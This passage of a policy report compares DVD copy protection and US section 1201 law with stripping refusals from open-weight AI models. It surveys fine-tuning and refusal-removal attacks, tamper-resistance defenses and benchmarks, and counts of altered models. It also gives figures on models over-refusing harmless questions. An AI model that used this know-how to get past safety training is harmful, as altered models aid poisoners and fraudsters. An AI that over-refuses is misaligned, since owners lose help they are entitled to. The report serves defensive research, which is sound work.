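Encryption usually protects a message from outsiders. The sender and the recipient share a key, so no one else can read the message. Copy protection has to keep the key from the customer who receives the film, even though the customer's player must contain it to unscramble the film. The maker can hide the key in a chip or disguise it in software, but the customer has the player and can search it for as long as they like.

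The film industry sold DVDs in encrypted form and licensed keys to the companies that made players. In October 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two anonymous collaborators released a program that unscrambled the discs. They could do this because one company had not properly hidden the key in its software player. Replacing the system would have left existing players unable to play new discs, so the studios went to court. A US judge ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop posting the program and linking to copies, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001. The program remained easy to find, and Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003.

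An AI model on the owner's hardware has the same weakness. To answer a question about blight, the farm robot's computer has to load the weights in usable form. If the maker encrypted them, the key is somewhere in the robot. If the maker used an open-weight model, anyone can download the original without a key. Either way, the knowledge that the toxic-agent refusal is meant to withhold is in weights the grower already has.

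### One break serves everyone

In 2002, Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues described the general problem of copy protection in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital files, from peer-to-peer networks to discs passed between friends. (The word now usually refers to hidden websites.) They assumed that some users will always manage to copy a widely distributed file, because experts will defeat the protection or the file will leak before anyone applies it. They also assumed that people will copy what interests them if they can, and that fast connections link these people.

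Under those assumptions, one person breaking the copy protection on a file is enough, because everyone else can download the unlocked copy. The paper also describes a worse failure, "break once, break everywhere," in which people can use what they learn from breaking one player to break all the others. The DVD program was an example. Similarly, a reliable method for removing refusals may work on the next model too, so posting the method may unlock more than posting a single model without its refusals.

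According to the paper, a lock's effect depends heavily on how easily people can find and download the unlocked copy. Even a sophisticated lock is ineffective if files spread instantly to everyone who wants them, but even a weak lock works very well if people share only within small, isolated groups. Real networks fall somewhere in between. Napster, the first hugely popular music-sharing service, kept a central index of its users' songs. When a court made it block copyrighted music, the index shrank and the users left.

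By this standard, refusals in open-weight models are hard to protect. People publish altered models on public sites with good search tools, and many model licenses allow them to. Unlike a site that hosts pirated films, a site that hosts lawfully altered models may face no copyright claims. However, Biddle and colleagues found that a tiny fraction of computers supplied most of the files on a supposedly decentralized network. If a few large sites likewise host most altered models, they could slow the spread considerably by removing some of them.

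### Inconvenience still changes what people do

Americans were spending about $16 billion a year on DVDs by the mid-2000s, after the discs' encryption had been broken. Copying a film took some skill and downloading one over a slow connection took a long time, while renting one cost a few dollars. The sales show that a business can survive after its copy protection is broken, but they don't show that the protection helped. Slow connections alone may have kept sales high.

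Studies of sales are more informative. William Volckmann (2024) examined 86 computer games that used the Denuvo copy protection system. Games lost about 20% of their total revenue on average when pirates broke the protection very soon after release, but the average loss was about zero when it lasted at least 12 weeks, presumably because most people willing to pay had already bought the game.

Copy protection can also reduce sales. The four major record labels dropped it from their digital music at different times, which allowed Laurina Zhang (2018) to compare albums with and without it. Removing the protection increased digital sales by about 10% overall and by about 30% for less popular albums, but top sellers gained nothing. Biddle and colleagues had predicted a similar effect, reasoning that adding security may drive customers to piracy because a locked song costs money and does less than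 the free copy.

Making pirated files harder to find can also increase legal sales. Brett Danaher and Michael Smith (2014) estimated that the US government's 2012 shutdown of the file-sharing site Megaupload raised the digital revenue of the film studios they studied by 6.5% to 8.5%. Other pirate sites were still running, but some people evidently didn't bother to look for them.

Most growers who want to disable the robot's slowing are probably like these customers, but people who want to make a toxic agent have a stronger motive than people who want a free film.

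### How far the comparison with AI goes

Nobody can recall a film or a model with its refusals removed once it has spread. A game earns most of its money soon after release, so a lock that lasts 12 weeks can give its publisher nearly all the protection it needs. But an altered model will be just as useful for explaining a toxic agent in its third year, so delaying the removal of refusals helps only if someone uses the time to prepare defenses, as Z.AI's security partners could during the staged release of GLM-5.3.

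In another respect, the model's developer is better off than a film's copyright owner. A pirated film has served its purpose once someone watches it, but a model without refusals harms no one until someone acts on its output.

The largest difference is that copy protection guards revenue, while a safety lock protects strangers from harm. A studio that loses a tenth of its sales to piracy can still make a good profit, but a poisoning victim cannot absorb the loss in the same way. A studio can also win customers back with lower prices and more convenience, as Biddle and colleagues recommended. An AI developer can use convenience to keep ordinary users on a model with its safeguards intact, but it cannot make that model attractive to a poisoner.

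The history of copy protection is therefore good evidence that altered copies of popular models will circulate, but weak evidence on whether developers should try to prevent this, because preventing a poisoning justifies far more effort than preventing a lost sale.

### What section 1201 bans

Section 1201 contains two main bans. One forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing a measure means decrypting, bypassing, removing, disabling or impairing it without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in normal operation, it requires some authorized information or process, such as a password or decryption key, to reach the work. A grower who broke the encryption on the robot's software to fit a new camera could violate this ban without pirating anything.

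The other ban covers trafficking, which means making, importing, selling or providing tools or services for circumvention. It applies if someone designs the tool mainly for that purpose, if the tool has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for breaking locks. A copyright owner can claim damages of $200 to $2,500 for each violation of either ban. Anyone who willfully violates either one for profit risks up to five years in prison for a first offense.

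Because the circumvention ban can block lawful activities, Congress allowed temporary exemptions. Every three years the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, collects evidence and makes recommendations to the Librarian of Congress, who adopts the exemptions. Applicants must show that the ban is harming lawful uses or probably will within three years. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) requires "the preponderance of the evidence", meaning that the conditions for an exemption are more likely than not to be met. The digital rights group EFF has criticized the procedure as burdensome and confusing, since even successful applicants must apply again to keep their exemptions.

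The exemptions lift only the ban on circumvention, because Congress gave the Librarian no power to exempt anyone from the ban on trafficking. It may therefore be legal for the grower to break the robot's lock but illegal for anyone to sell the grower a program that does it. Growers who can write such a program themselves benefit from the exemption. Others could look for a mechanic, but a mechanic who advertises lock-breaking takes a legal risk, because the trafficking ban also covers services.

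State repair laws and Deere's settlement with the FTC avoid this problem by requiring the manufacturer to supply the tool. An owner who uses that tool has the manufacturer's permission, so using it is not circumvention.

Section 1201 and the Clean Air Act both target sellers. The Clean Air Act bans a product for defeating a pollution control, while Section 1201 bans one for opening a lock, even if the buyer needs to open that lock for a lawful repair.

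### Opening vehicle software

Car owners first won an exemption in 2015. EFF (2015) told the Copyright Office that manufacturers had locked the software in most vehicles, so owners could not access it without legal risk. Its evidence that many people wanted access included a car-hacking handbook that was downloaded 300,000 times in two weeks. Long Tail Pipe's *EPA opposed DMCA exemption which could enable research of Dieselgate-like software problems* (2015) describes the two proposals before the Office, one for diagnosis, repair and modification, and the other for security and safety research.

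The EPA objected to the exemptions, warning in a letter quoted in Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM* that they would "slow or reverse gains made under the Clean Air Act" and hinder enforcement of the tampering ban. The agency had reason to worry, because it had already taken action against companies that sold emissions defeat devices.

The Volkswagen scandal broke in September 2015. Car makers had told the Copyright Office that individuals would violate emissions laws if they could access the code. EFF pointed out that a manufacturer had already violated them across an entire fleet, and that the circumvention ban had shielded its software from outside investigators. This was a strong argument for the research exemption but a weaker one for modification, since Volkswagen's misconduct did not make owners any less likely to tamper.

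The Librarian granted both exemptions that October but delayed them for a year so that the EPA and other agencies could prepare. The repair exemption did not cover mechanics working for the owner. TopSpeed reports that it also excluded entertainment systems and telematics (equipment that exchanges data with the outside world), and that modified vehicles still had to meet emissions rules.

Later evidence suggests that the EPA was relying on the wrong law. Its count of diesel pickups with deleted emissions controls starts in 2009, about seven years before the exemption took effect, and companies sold the deletion software while section 1201 still applied in full. Copyright law is also badly suited to controlling pollution, because the circumvention ban applies equally to tuners who lower emissions and those who raise them, whereas the Clean Air Act allows them to be treated differently.

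Exemptions for repair have since grown. In 2018 the Librarian dropped the requirement that vehicle owners do the work themselves. Robertson (2021), in *The US Copyright Office just struck a blow*, reported a wider set of repair exemptions that included medical devices. The medical exemption remained in place in 2024 despite what an advocate quoted by TechNation called "significant opposition" from manufacturers.

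The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended adding commercial food equipment of the kind used in shops and restaurants to the exemptions. The repair groups behind the request had asked for all commercial and industrial equipment, including construction machines and factory controllers, but the Register found too little evidence for so broad a class.

The vehicle exemption covers farm vehicles and allows lawful modification as well as repair, so it probably covers a robot that drives around a field. If the grower bolted that robot's arm to the floor of a packing shed, the arm might have no exemption, even if it ran the same model.

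In the current round, the Register announced on October 28, 2026 that she would recommend renewing every existing exemption but one, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The renewed exemptions would last from October 2027 to October 2030. The Office grouped the contested and new requests into ten classes, with the first comments due on December 7, 2026 and the last on March 22, 2027.

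The exception is medical device repair, which has to go through the full procedure again. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investment newsletter, explains that a manufacturers' association submitted new sworn statements and argued that servicing software and manuals are separate works, behind separate locks, which makers license and sell apart from the machine. This argument is about who earns money from repairs, and it would apply equally to a device that could not hurt anyone. A repair company told the Office that such locks had forced it to choose between the manufacturer's inflated prices and a machine that didn't work.

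### The AI research petition

In the 2024 round, the Copyright Office also considered whether AI researchers needed an exemption. Jonathan Weiss asked for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models to study their biases. The security company HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and others supported a broader exemption covering research into discrimination, synthetic sexual imagery and other harmful outputs. Much of this work is red-teaming, or attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.

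The researchers said that AI companies could close their accounts, limit their requests, and block the outputs they wanted to study. They feared that getting around these obstacles might violate section 1201. A Justice Department office that prosecutes computer crime wrote to stress the value of such research. One of the opponents, the organization that licenses DVD encryption, worried that the exemption would cover disc players and televisions that contain AI.

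The Register refused the exemption because section 1201 did not seem to be what was stopping the researchers. The U.S. Copyright Office called the research valuable and said that any copying that needed an excuse would probably count as fair use. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) singled out the refusal from the rest of the final rule.

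Breaking into a password system could be circumvention, she argued, but the researchers were opening new accounts with valid credentials, which most courts do not regard as circumvention. Limits on the number of requests slow users down but do not require a key. In her view, safeguards against harmful output, such as filters and refusal training, also do not control access to a work, because users can get past them with an almost unlimited range of ordinary prompts. A prompt designed to trick a model into answering goes through the same process as any other prompt.

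The Register also found no clear case of someone abandoning research because of section 1201. One researcher lost two accounts with the image service Midjourney, opened two more and finished the project. An exemption would not have stopped Midjourney from closing the accounts, because a company can enforce its terms of service whatever copyright law allows. The Register added that an unnecessary exemption might do harm by implying that similar work the exemption didn't cover was illegal.

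The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, agreed with most of this reasoning but wanted to grant the request. It thought tricking a model into revealing its hidden instructions could be circumvention. It also gave more weight to researchers who said the law discouraged them. The Register is probably right that an exemption would have done little about closed accounts. But researchers who give up a project after talking to a lawyer rarely leave a record of it, so the Register may have missed part of the problem by demanding concrete examples.

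The decision was mainly about hosted services. Supporters mentioned research on open-weight models but gave no example of section 1201 hampering it. One of their own sources said that researchers favored Meta's downloadable models because nobody could close their accounts.

### Whether section 1201 reaches openly licensed weights

Section 1201 probably does not prohibit fine-tuning the refusals out of an openly licensed model. A developer who sued would face at least three difficulties.

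Copyright may not protect a model's weights. The U.S. Copyright Office noted in 2024 that nobody had conclusively determined whether it protects generative AI models. Programmers write the software that trains a model, but an automatic process sets the weights, and US copyright requires a human author.

Even if copyright protects the weights, the refusal doesn't control access to them, because the owner already has the whole file and can read every number in it. In 2004 a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim by the printer maker Lexmark, which had sued a company under section 1201 for selling chips for other firms' toner cartridges. Lexmark's printers checked each cartridge, but anyone who bought a printer could read its software from memory. The court reasoned that a lock on the back door of a house doesn't control access to the house if the front door has no lock.

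The Register reached much the same conclusion about fine-tuning. She thought refusal training was unlikely to be an effective control, partly because ordinary, harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident. Her view doesn't bind the courts, and she based it on limited evidence, but a developer arguing the opposite would have trouble dismissing it.

The third difficulty is that circumvention means acting without the copyright owner's authority, and an open license that allows modification gives that authority in advance. A license that forbids removing safeguards would weaken this defense, but the developer would still have to overcome the other two difficulties.

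If the refusal is not an access control, a tool for removing it is not a circumvention tool. Section 1201 is therefore of little use against people who publish such tools or share the altered models.

A robot maker has a better claim if it actually locks the model, for example by encrypting the robot's storage. If that storage also holds control software written by the maker's own programmers, breaking the encryption would give the grower access to a copyrighted program, even if anyone could download the model for free. The vehicle exemption might allow the grower to do this for a repair or a lawful modification, but a company that sold the grower the means to break the encryption could still be liable.

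Section 1201 would therefore probably protect the robot's parts rule more than its toxic-agent refusal, although the parts rule has the weaker safety justification. The maker could try to extend that protection to the refusal by adding a filter to the encrypted software. The grower would then have to break the encryption to remove the filter from the robot, but could still run the original open-weight model without the filter on a laptop.

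## Safety training in open-weight models and how well it survives modification

If the farm robot's maker used an open-weight model, copyright law and encryption can do little to protect the robot's toxic-agent refusal. How hard the refusal is to remove then depends mainly on how the developer trained the model, and ordinary safety training does very little to resist tampering. Researchers have been trying to improve on it since at least 2023. Some of their methods make removal harder, but independent tests have usually found the protection weaker than first reported, and several methods make the model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks.

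### Why refusals are fragile

Safety training comes after the much longer training that gives a model its broad knowledge. It makes the model likely to decline certain requests, such as those about toxic agents, but leaves in place the chemistry knowledge the model would use to answer them. Someone can therefore remove the refusal without teaching the model about toxic agents.

The change needed to remove a model's refusals can be small. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) describes a 2024 paper in which Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request.

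Researchers have also tried to remove the knowledge itself, using extra training called unlearning. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier unlearning methods on a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights. On multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons, where guessing earns 25%, the original model scored 70.5%, and the unlearning methods cut this to about 30%. After a range of fine-tuning attacks, the scores rose to 61% and 65% on average. The attacks were very brief compared with the original training, so the methods had probably hidden much of the knowledge without removing it, though some of the recovery may have been new learning.

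### Losing a safeguard by accident

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* According to *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), Qi's team deliberately defeated the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten harmful examples at a cost of less than $0.20. The team also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, a finding that matters more to ordinary owners.

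Later models have the same weakness as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now obsolete. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that harmless fine-tuning made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. They scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied and were specific and convincing. The Llama 3 model with eight billion weights averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after deliberate attacks.

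The 0.35 figure probably overstates the risk to a typical owner. For each kind of fine-tuning, the researchers tried 40 configurations and reported the one that did the most damage without making the model much less capable. A grower who trains the robot on squash photographs would use one configuration, chosen because it recognized squash well.

Still, few growers will think to ask a squash-picking robot about toxic agents after retraining it, so the maker could supply a short set of test questions to run each time. Owners who want to keep the refusals can also mix examples of safe behavior into their training data, one of several precautions Wang and colleagues list. These measures work only if the owner cooperates, but owners who weaken a safeguard by accident will usually cooperate.

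### Training against simulated tampering

Stopping an owner who doesn't cooperate is much harder, because the developer has to build the protection into the weights before publishing them. Tamirisa and colleagues developed the best-known attempt, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. During training, they repeatedly attack a copy of the model and adjust the original so that the same attack would do less damage.

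TAR searches for the weights, written θ, that make this sum as small as possible:

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is high when the attacked model does what the attacker wants. E means the average over many simulated attacks. The first half of the sum therefore penalizes a model for becoming harmful after someone tampers with it, even if it was harmless before.

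The second half protects ordinary performance. For each piece of harmless text x, L_retain adds two quantities and averages the result:

L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖²

L_LM is the model's error in predicting the text. The other term measures how far the model's internal activity, h_θ(x), has moved from its activity before tamper-resistance training, h_0(x). The two λ values set the balance between tamper resistance and ability. Raising λ_TR puts more weight on resistance, which usually makes the model less capable.

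In each round, the simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The developer measures how harmful the copy has become and uses the result to adjust the original. Calculating exactly how each original weight affected the attacked copy would take too much computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. For dangerous knowledge, the researchers ran 750 rounds.

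The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. Earlier work had trained models to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack but was low after that, so the attacker quickly recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word. This approach eventually held up throughout the simulated attack.

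TAR was tested on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with up to 26 attacks, many of which were not used in training. The scores below are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. On the dangerous subjects, guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Original model | Four other defenses, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, original model | General knowledge, TAR |
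|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 61.3–66.0 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 44.3–47.5 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3–42.2 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

These results were much better than those of any earlier method. But the method also lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 percentage points on average, a large drop for a developer to accept when its customers compare models by such scores.

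Some attacks succeeded despite the averages. Four of the 26 biology attacks brought the score back to 60% or more, close to the undefended model's, and an attacker who wants to publish an altered model needs only one method that works. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less effective against kinds of fine-tuning unlike those it was trained to resist. They suggested that developers could patch such gaps as they found them, though that would help only with future models.

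TAR did much less for refusals. After tampering, an ordinary Llama 3 model gave harmful answers in 72.5% of attempts to get them, compared with 63.9% for the TAR version (the paper's text gives 61.7%). TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. On these figures, the robot's maker would give up a good deal of quality for refusals that still usually fail after tampering.

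### Self-destructing models

TAR is designed to make harmful retraining fail. With a self-destructing model, the retraining is supposed to succeed but destroy all the model's other abilities. Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023 and tried it on a small, older kind of language model. Wang and colleagues developed a version for modern chatbots, called SEAM.

Fine-tuning follows a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the model's error on the training examples. Normally the gradient for harmful examples and the gradient for ordinary tasks are not in conflict, so an attacker can follow the first without doing much damage to the second. SEAM trains the model so that they point in opposite directions. Each step toward harmful answers is then also a step away from competence. Its objective is to minimize:

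L_ul + α · L_up + β · L_sd, where L_sd = sim(g_a, g_b)

L_sd is the similarity between the harmful gradient g_a and the ordinary gradient g_b, and it is lowest when they point in opposite directions. L_ul moves the model further from harmful answers from the start, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage in taking them. L_up trains the model to keep giving proper refusals. The constants α and β set the balance between these terms.

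Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on five Llama and Qwen models with three to eight billion weights. They reported that weak attacks left the models mostly harmless and strong attacks made them unusable. They also reported that without an attack, the models kept their general ability and owners could still fine-tune them for legitimate tasks. The attack examples were not used in SEAM's training but came from the same collection, so the results are weaker evidence about attackers who use unfamiliar data.

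Self-destruction also deters attackers less than it might seem to, because someone who ruins one copy can download another, losing only some time and computing power. An honest owner might lose more. Suppose the grower fine-tunes the robot on questions about pesticide poisoning so that it can advise farm workers. Those examples could resemble harmful ones closely enough to trigger the defense, and the robot might get worse at everything with no explanation, much as failed sensors slowed honest owners' diesels.

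### TamperBench

Defenses are hard to compare when each inventor chooses the attacks and the scoring. A review by Casper, Robert Kirk of the UK AI Security Institute, and colleagues found that defenses did much worse in independent tests than their inventors claimed. Inventors often reported that a defense withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attacked the defenses, the best withstood only several hundred steps. Even a defense that survives thousands of steps may add only minutes of work and tens of dollars to an attack.

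For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues ran the same test on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 with built-in defenses. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each model, two of which used harmless training data to imitate accidents. For every pairing of model and attack, they searched 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth.

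That last condition makes the benchmark more realistic. Without it, the search can find a model that complies with every request but has very little knowledge. One Qwen model's knowledge score fell from 59% to 18% when the condition was absent. Such a model would look dangerous on a test of compliance but might give a poisoner little useful help.

Every model failed, with the worst attack on each producing a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models didn't seem to hold up better. In smaller trials, a model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93.

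After tampering, the Llama models trained to follow instructions often scored as more harmful than the base versions. They refused about as often, but gave better answers to harmful requests. Training that makes a model more useful to its owner can also make it more useful to an attacker.

TAR reduced Llama 3's worst score by 0.12, more than the other built-in defenses did, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on general knowledge, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Most of the difference came from wrong answers, and some came from answers that weren't in the requested format.

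TamperBench also applied seven defenses to three models each. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of them cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, lower than many attackers would accept, and still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or higher. Another, a self-degrading defense similar in concept to SEAM, made almost no difference on two of the models. TamperBench did not test SEAM itself.

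The defenses did better against a much weaker attack, in which only a small share of the training examples were harmful. Once tuned for this situation, one defense cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. This could help an owner whose training data contains a few bad examples. The existing defenses may be more useful for preventing accidents than for stopping attackers, though most were designed mainly to stop attackers.

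TamperBench provides only limited evidence about TAR. It measures refusals, whereas TAR's best results were in restricting dangerous knowledge. Most of the models it tests are small by current standards, and the seven defenses mostly used settings their developers had recommended for other conditions. Better settings might help somewhat, but when the researchers tuned two of the defenses, full-strength attacks still defeated both.

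### Newer defenses

One reason TAR is weak may be that it practices against attacks that are too short. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University, describes a method called PATCHER that simulates 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning in its standard version. It records the total change in the weights, δ, then trains the model to keep refusing when someone adds that change:

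α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

L is the model's error in producing safe answers. The first term measures this error after the simulated attack, and the second measures it before. PATCHER reuses each δ for up to 1,000 training steps, whereas TAR needs new attacks for every step, so the longer simulations remain practical. Training took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training. A faster version took 1.55 hours but needed more than twice the memory.

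The main experiments used a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. After malicious fine-tuning on the kind of data used in PATCHER's training, the PATCHER model answered 18.2% of harmful requests on one benchmark, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. On data less like that used in training, the gap was sometimes much smaller, with 71.4% against 76.1% in one case. The protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples. In the same experiments, a model trained with TAR answered 91.2% of requests, which was worse than a model with no special defense, though the developers of PATCHER, a rival method, designed the comparison.

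Even 18.2% understates a person's chance of eventually succeeding, because it is the share of requests that succeed, and someone whose request fails can rephrase it and try again.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, September 2026) presents a defense against people who remove refusals without fine-tuning, which is cheaper and takes less skill than fine-tuning. The defense adds decoy signals to the model, so someone who tries to find and remove the refusal behavior is likely to remove a decoy instead.

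Against the standard form of this attack, the defense kept the rate of harmful answers below 10% in six families of models. In Llama 3, the rate fell from 85% to about 2%. Each attempt at tuning the defense takes about two minutes on one high-end chip, compared with one to 15 hours for the alternatives, so a developer could easily apply it to every new release. Llama 3's general knowledge score fell only from 68.1% to 66.8%.

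The results were weaker against attackers who adapted. When the attacker searched again for the source of the refusals after each removal, up to 65% of harmful requests succeeded. The best of the more resource-intensive defenses allowed 58%. Muhamed and colleagues also assumed that the attacker would not use fine-tuning and had no copy of the model from before they added the decoys, so the decoys cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public.

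The paper also shows that a defense can look stronger than it is if it makes the model refuse too many harmless questions to be useful. Llama 3 protected with one older method gave few harmful answers under the standard attack, but it answered only 21% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 95% for the undefended model.

An attacker can modify a model in whatever way its developer has not defended against. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that defenses built against fine-tuning, including a self-destructive one, have failed against other modifications that require fewer resources.

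### What developers ship

Casper and colleagues examined the technical documents for ten of the most widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. The developers included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Z.AI. None of the documents mentioned tamper-resistant training. Developers sometimes do safety work without publishing it, so some may have used it anyway, and others may have adopted it since. But a company that had invested in it would have good reason to advertise it.

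OpenAI was the only one of the ten to report testing its model, gpt-oss, against harmful fine-tuning before release. The testing doesn't make the model harder to alter, but it shows the developer how dangerous an altered copy would be, which is arguably more useful to know when the safeguards are likely to be removed.

Developers are understandably reluctant to use tamper-resistant training because it costs money, often lowers a model's scores, and mostly benefits strangers, as a truck's emissions controls do. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that technical methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models "remain immature." Newer methods have improved on TAR in some respects, but no published test shows that any of them withstands every kind of attack.

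### How common modified models are

In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker. Other counts are higher because they use different definitions. *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the security company 10a Labs (2026), counted 12,360 relevant uploads to the site between January 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original altered models and 8,164 were compressed copies, which run more easily on ordinary computers. Most of the rest were blends of several models.

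In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each. Their definition includes models that never had safeguards, such as the most popular one, a raw model with over 19 million downloads that its developer released without safety training. The download figures are therefore poor evidence of how many people want safeguards removed.

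Even the largest of these counts is less than 2% of the 700,000 language models that Hugging Face hosted by June 2024. But the share of uploads is a poor measure of use, and nobody knows how many people run these models or what share of owners modify their own.

The number of altered models has grown quickly since late 2025, when a developer released software that automated most of the work of altering a model. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original altered models a month before the release and about 338 a month afterward. This is an example of the "break once, break everywhere" problem that Biddle and colleagues described.

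The use of altered models seems to have depended more on convenience than on how many were available. The number of new applications built on them rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This increase began before the new software appeared and coincided with improvements in a service that makes models easy to download and run.

Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Removing a few busy accounts would probably slow the spread, but each original already had 2.4 compressed copies on average, often under other people's accounts or on other sites. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had spread to at least one of five other platforms.

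### Why people remove refusals

Some people want altered models for crime. 10a Labs classified 25% of 1,643 applications built on altered models as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. It judged the other 75% ambiguous. Casper and colleagues report that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

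Altered models also become more dangerous as the originals improve. In September 2026 Anthropic tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and found it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, a version without its safety restrictions complied with every harmful request, as Stokel-Walker reports.

Many of the ambiguous uses may be legitimate. Security professionals need to test whether an attack would work on their own systems, and a model that refuses to discuss attacks doesn't help them much. In the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward accepts that unrestricted models are effective defensive tools for this work. The developer of one program for removing refusals said that most of the demand came from legitimate research, but that developer has an interest in saying so, and 10a Labs' figures don't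 show whether the claim is true.

Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, took the opposing view in the same article, arguing that the benefits don't outweigh the risks and that nobody can control a model after its release. Woodward also has doubts about leaving such models open to everyone. He told Stokel-Walker that skilled criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that distributing copies with the safeguards already removed on a large scale helps unskilled ones. A security company that needs an unrestricted model could make its own or get one from a supplier that checks its customers. That would be less convenient for independent researchers, who do a good deal of useful security work and may have no company to vouch for them.

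Other owners want a model that answers ordinary questions. Models often refuse harmless requests, a problem known as over-refusal. When Muhamed and colleagues gave an unmodified Google model, Gemma 2, 250 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, it answered only about 80% of them. A grower whose dog has just been in the shed needs to know at once how much of a weedkiller would poison a dog. Some refusals protect nobody, such as the political ones that R1 1776 removed.

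Over-refusal gives honest owners a reason to download an altered model, and most altered models also answer harmful questions. The grower who wanted advice about the dog may end up with a robot that will also explain how to make a toxic agent. Arditi, whose work helped make these changes possible, has called for research into ways for owners to customize a model without removing nearly all its restrictions. Developers can reduce demand for altered models by training their own to refuse innocent questions less often. That would not stop a poisoner, but fewer ordinary owners would end up running a model with no safeguards because the original wrongly refused one question.

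## Limits an owner cannot easily undo: missing knowledge, sealed hardware and remote checks

Removing the farm robot's refusal to help make toxic agents benefits an owner only if the model knows how to make them. Developers can try to keep that knowledge out of the model from the start. The robot's maker can also build hardware that runs only approved software, or withhold services from robots that owners have altered. None of these limits relies on a trained refusal, but people can get around all of them.

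### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A language model learns from a large collection of text, much of it from the web. Data filtering removes text about a dangerous subject before training. An attacker who removes a filtered model's refusal behavior still has to supply the missing knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known test of this idea, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tried to keep fairly harmless biology that stands in for knowledge about biological weapons out of the training data.

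Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to need the second stage and went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small AI classifier checked whether each remaining document was actually about the dangerous subject. It could keep a notice telling people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens, but remove a document on how to create a pathogen.

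For most of the training, the researchers removed every document the word list caught, about 8% of the total. They used the classifier only in the final phase of training some models, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5%. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

They then fine-tuned the filtered models on papers about the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what defenses added after training could withstand. The main defense in the comparison was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it starts to process a forbidden subject. The researchers left out TAR, the tamper-resistant training method, because it needs a lot of computing power and has side effects.

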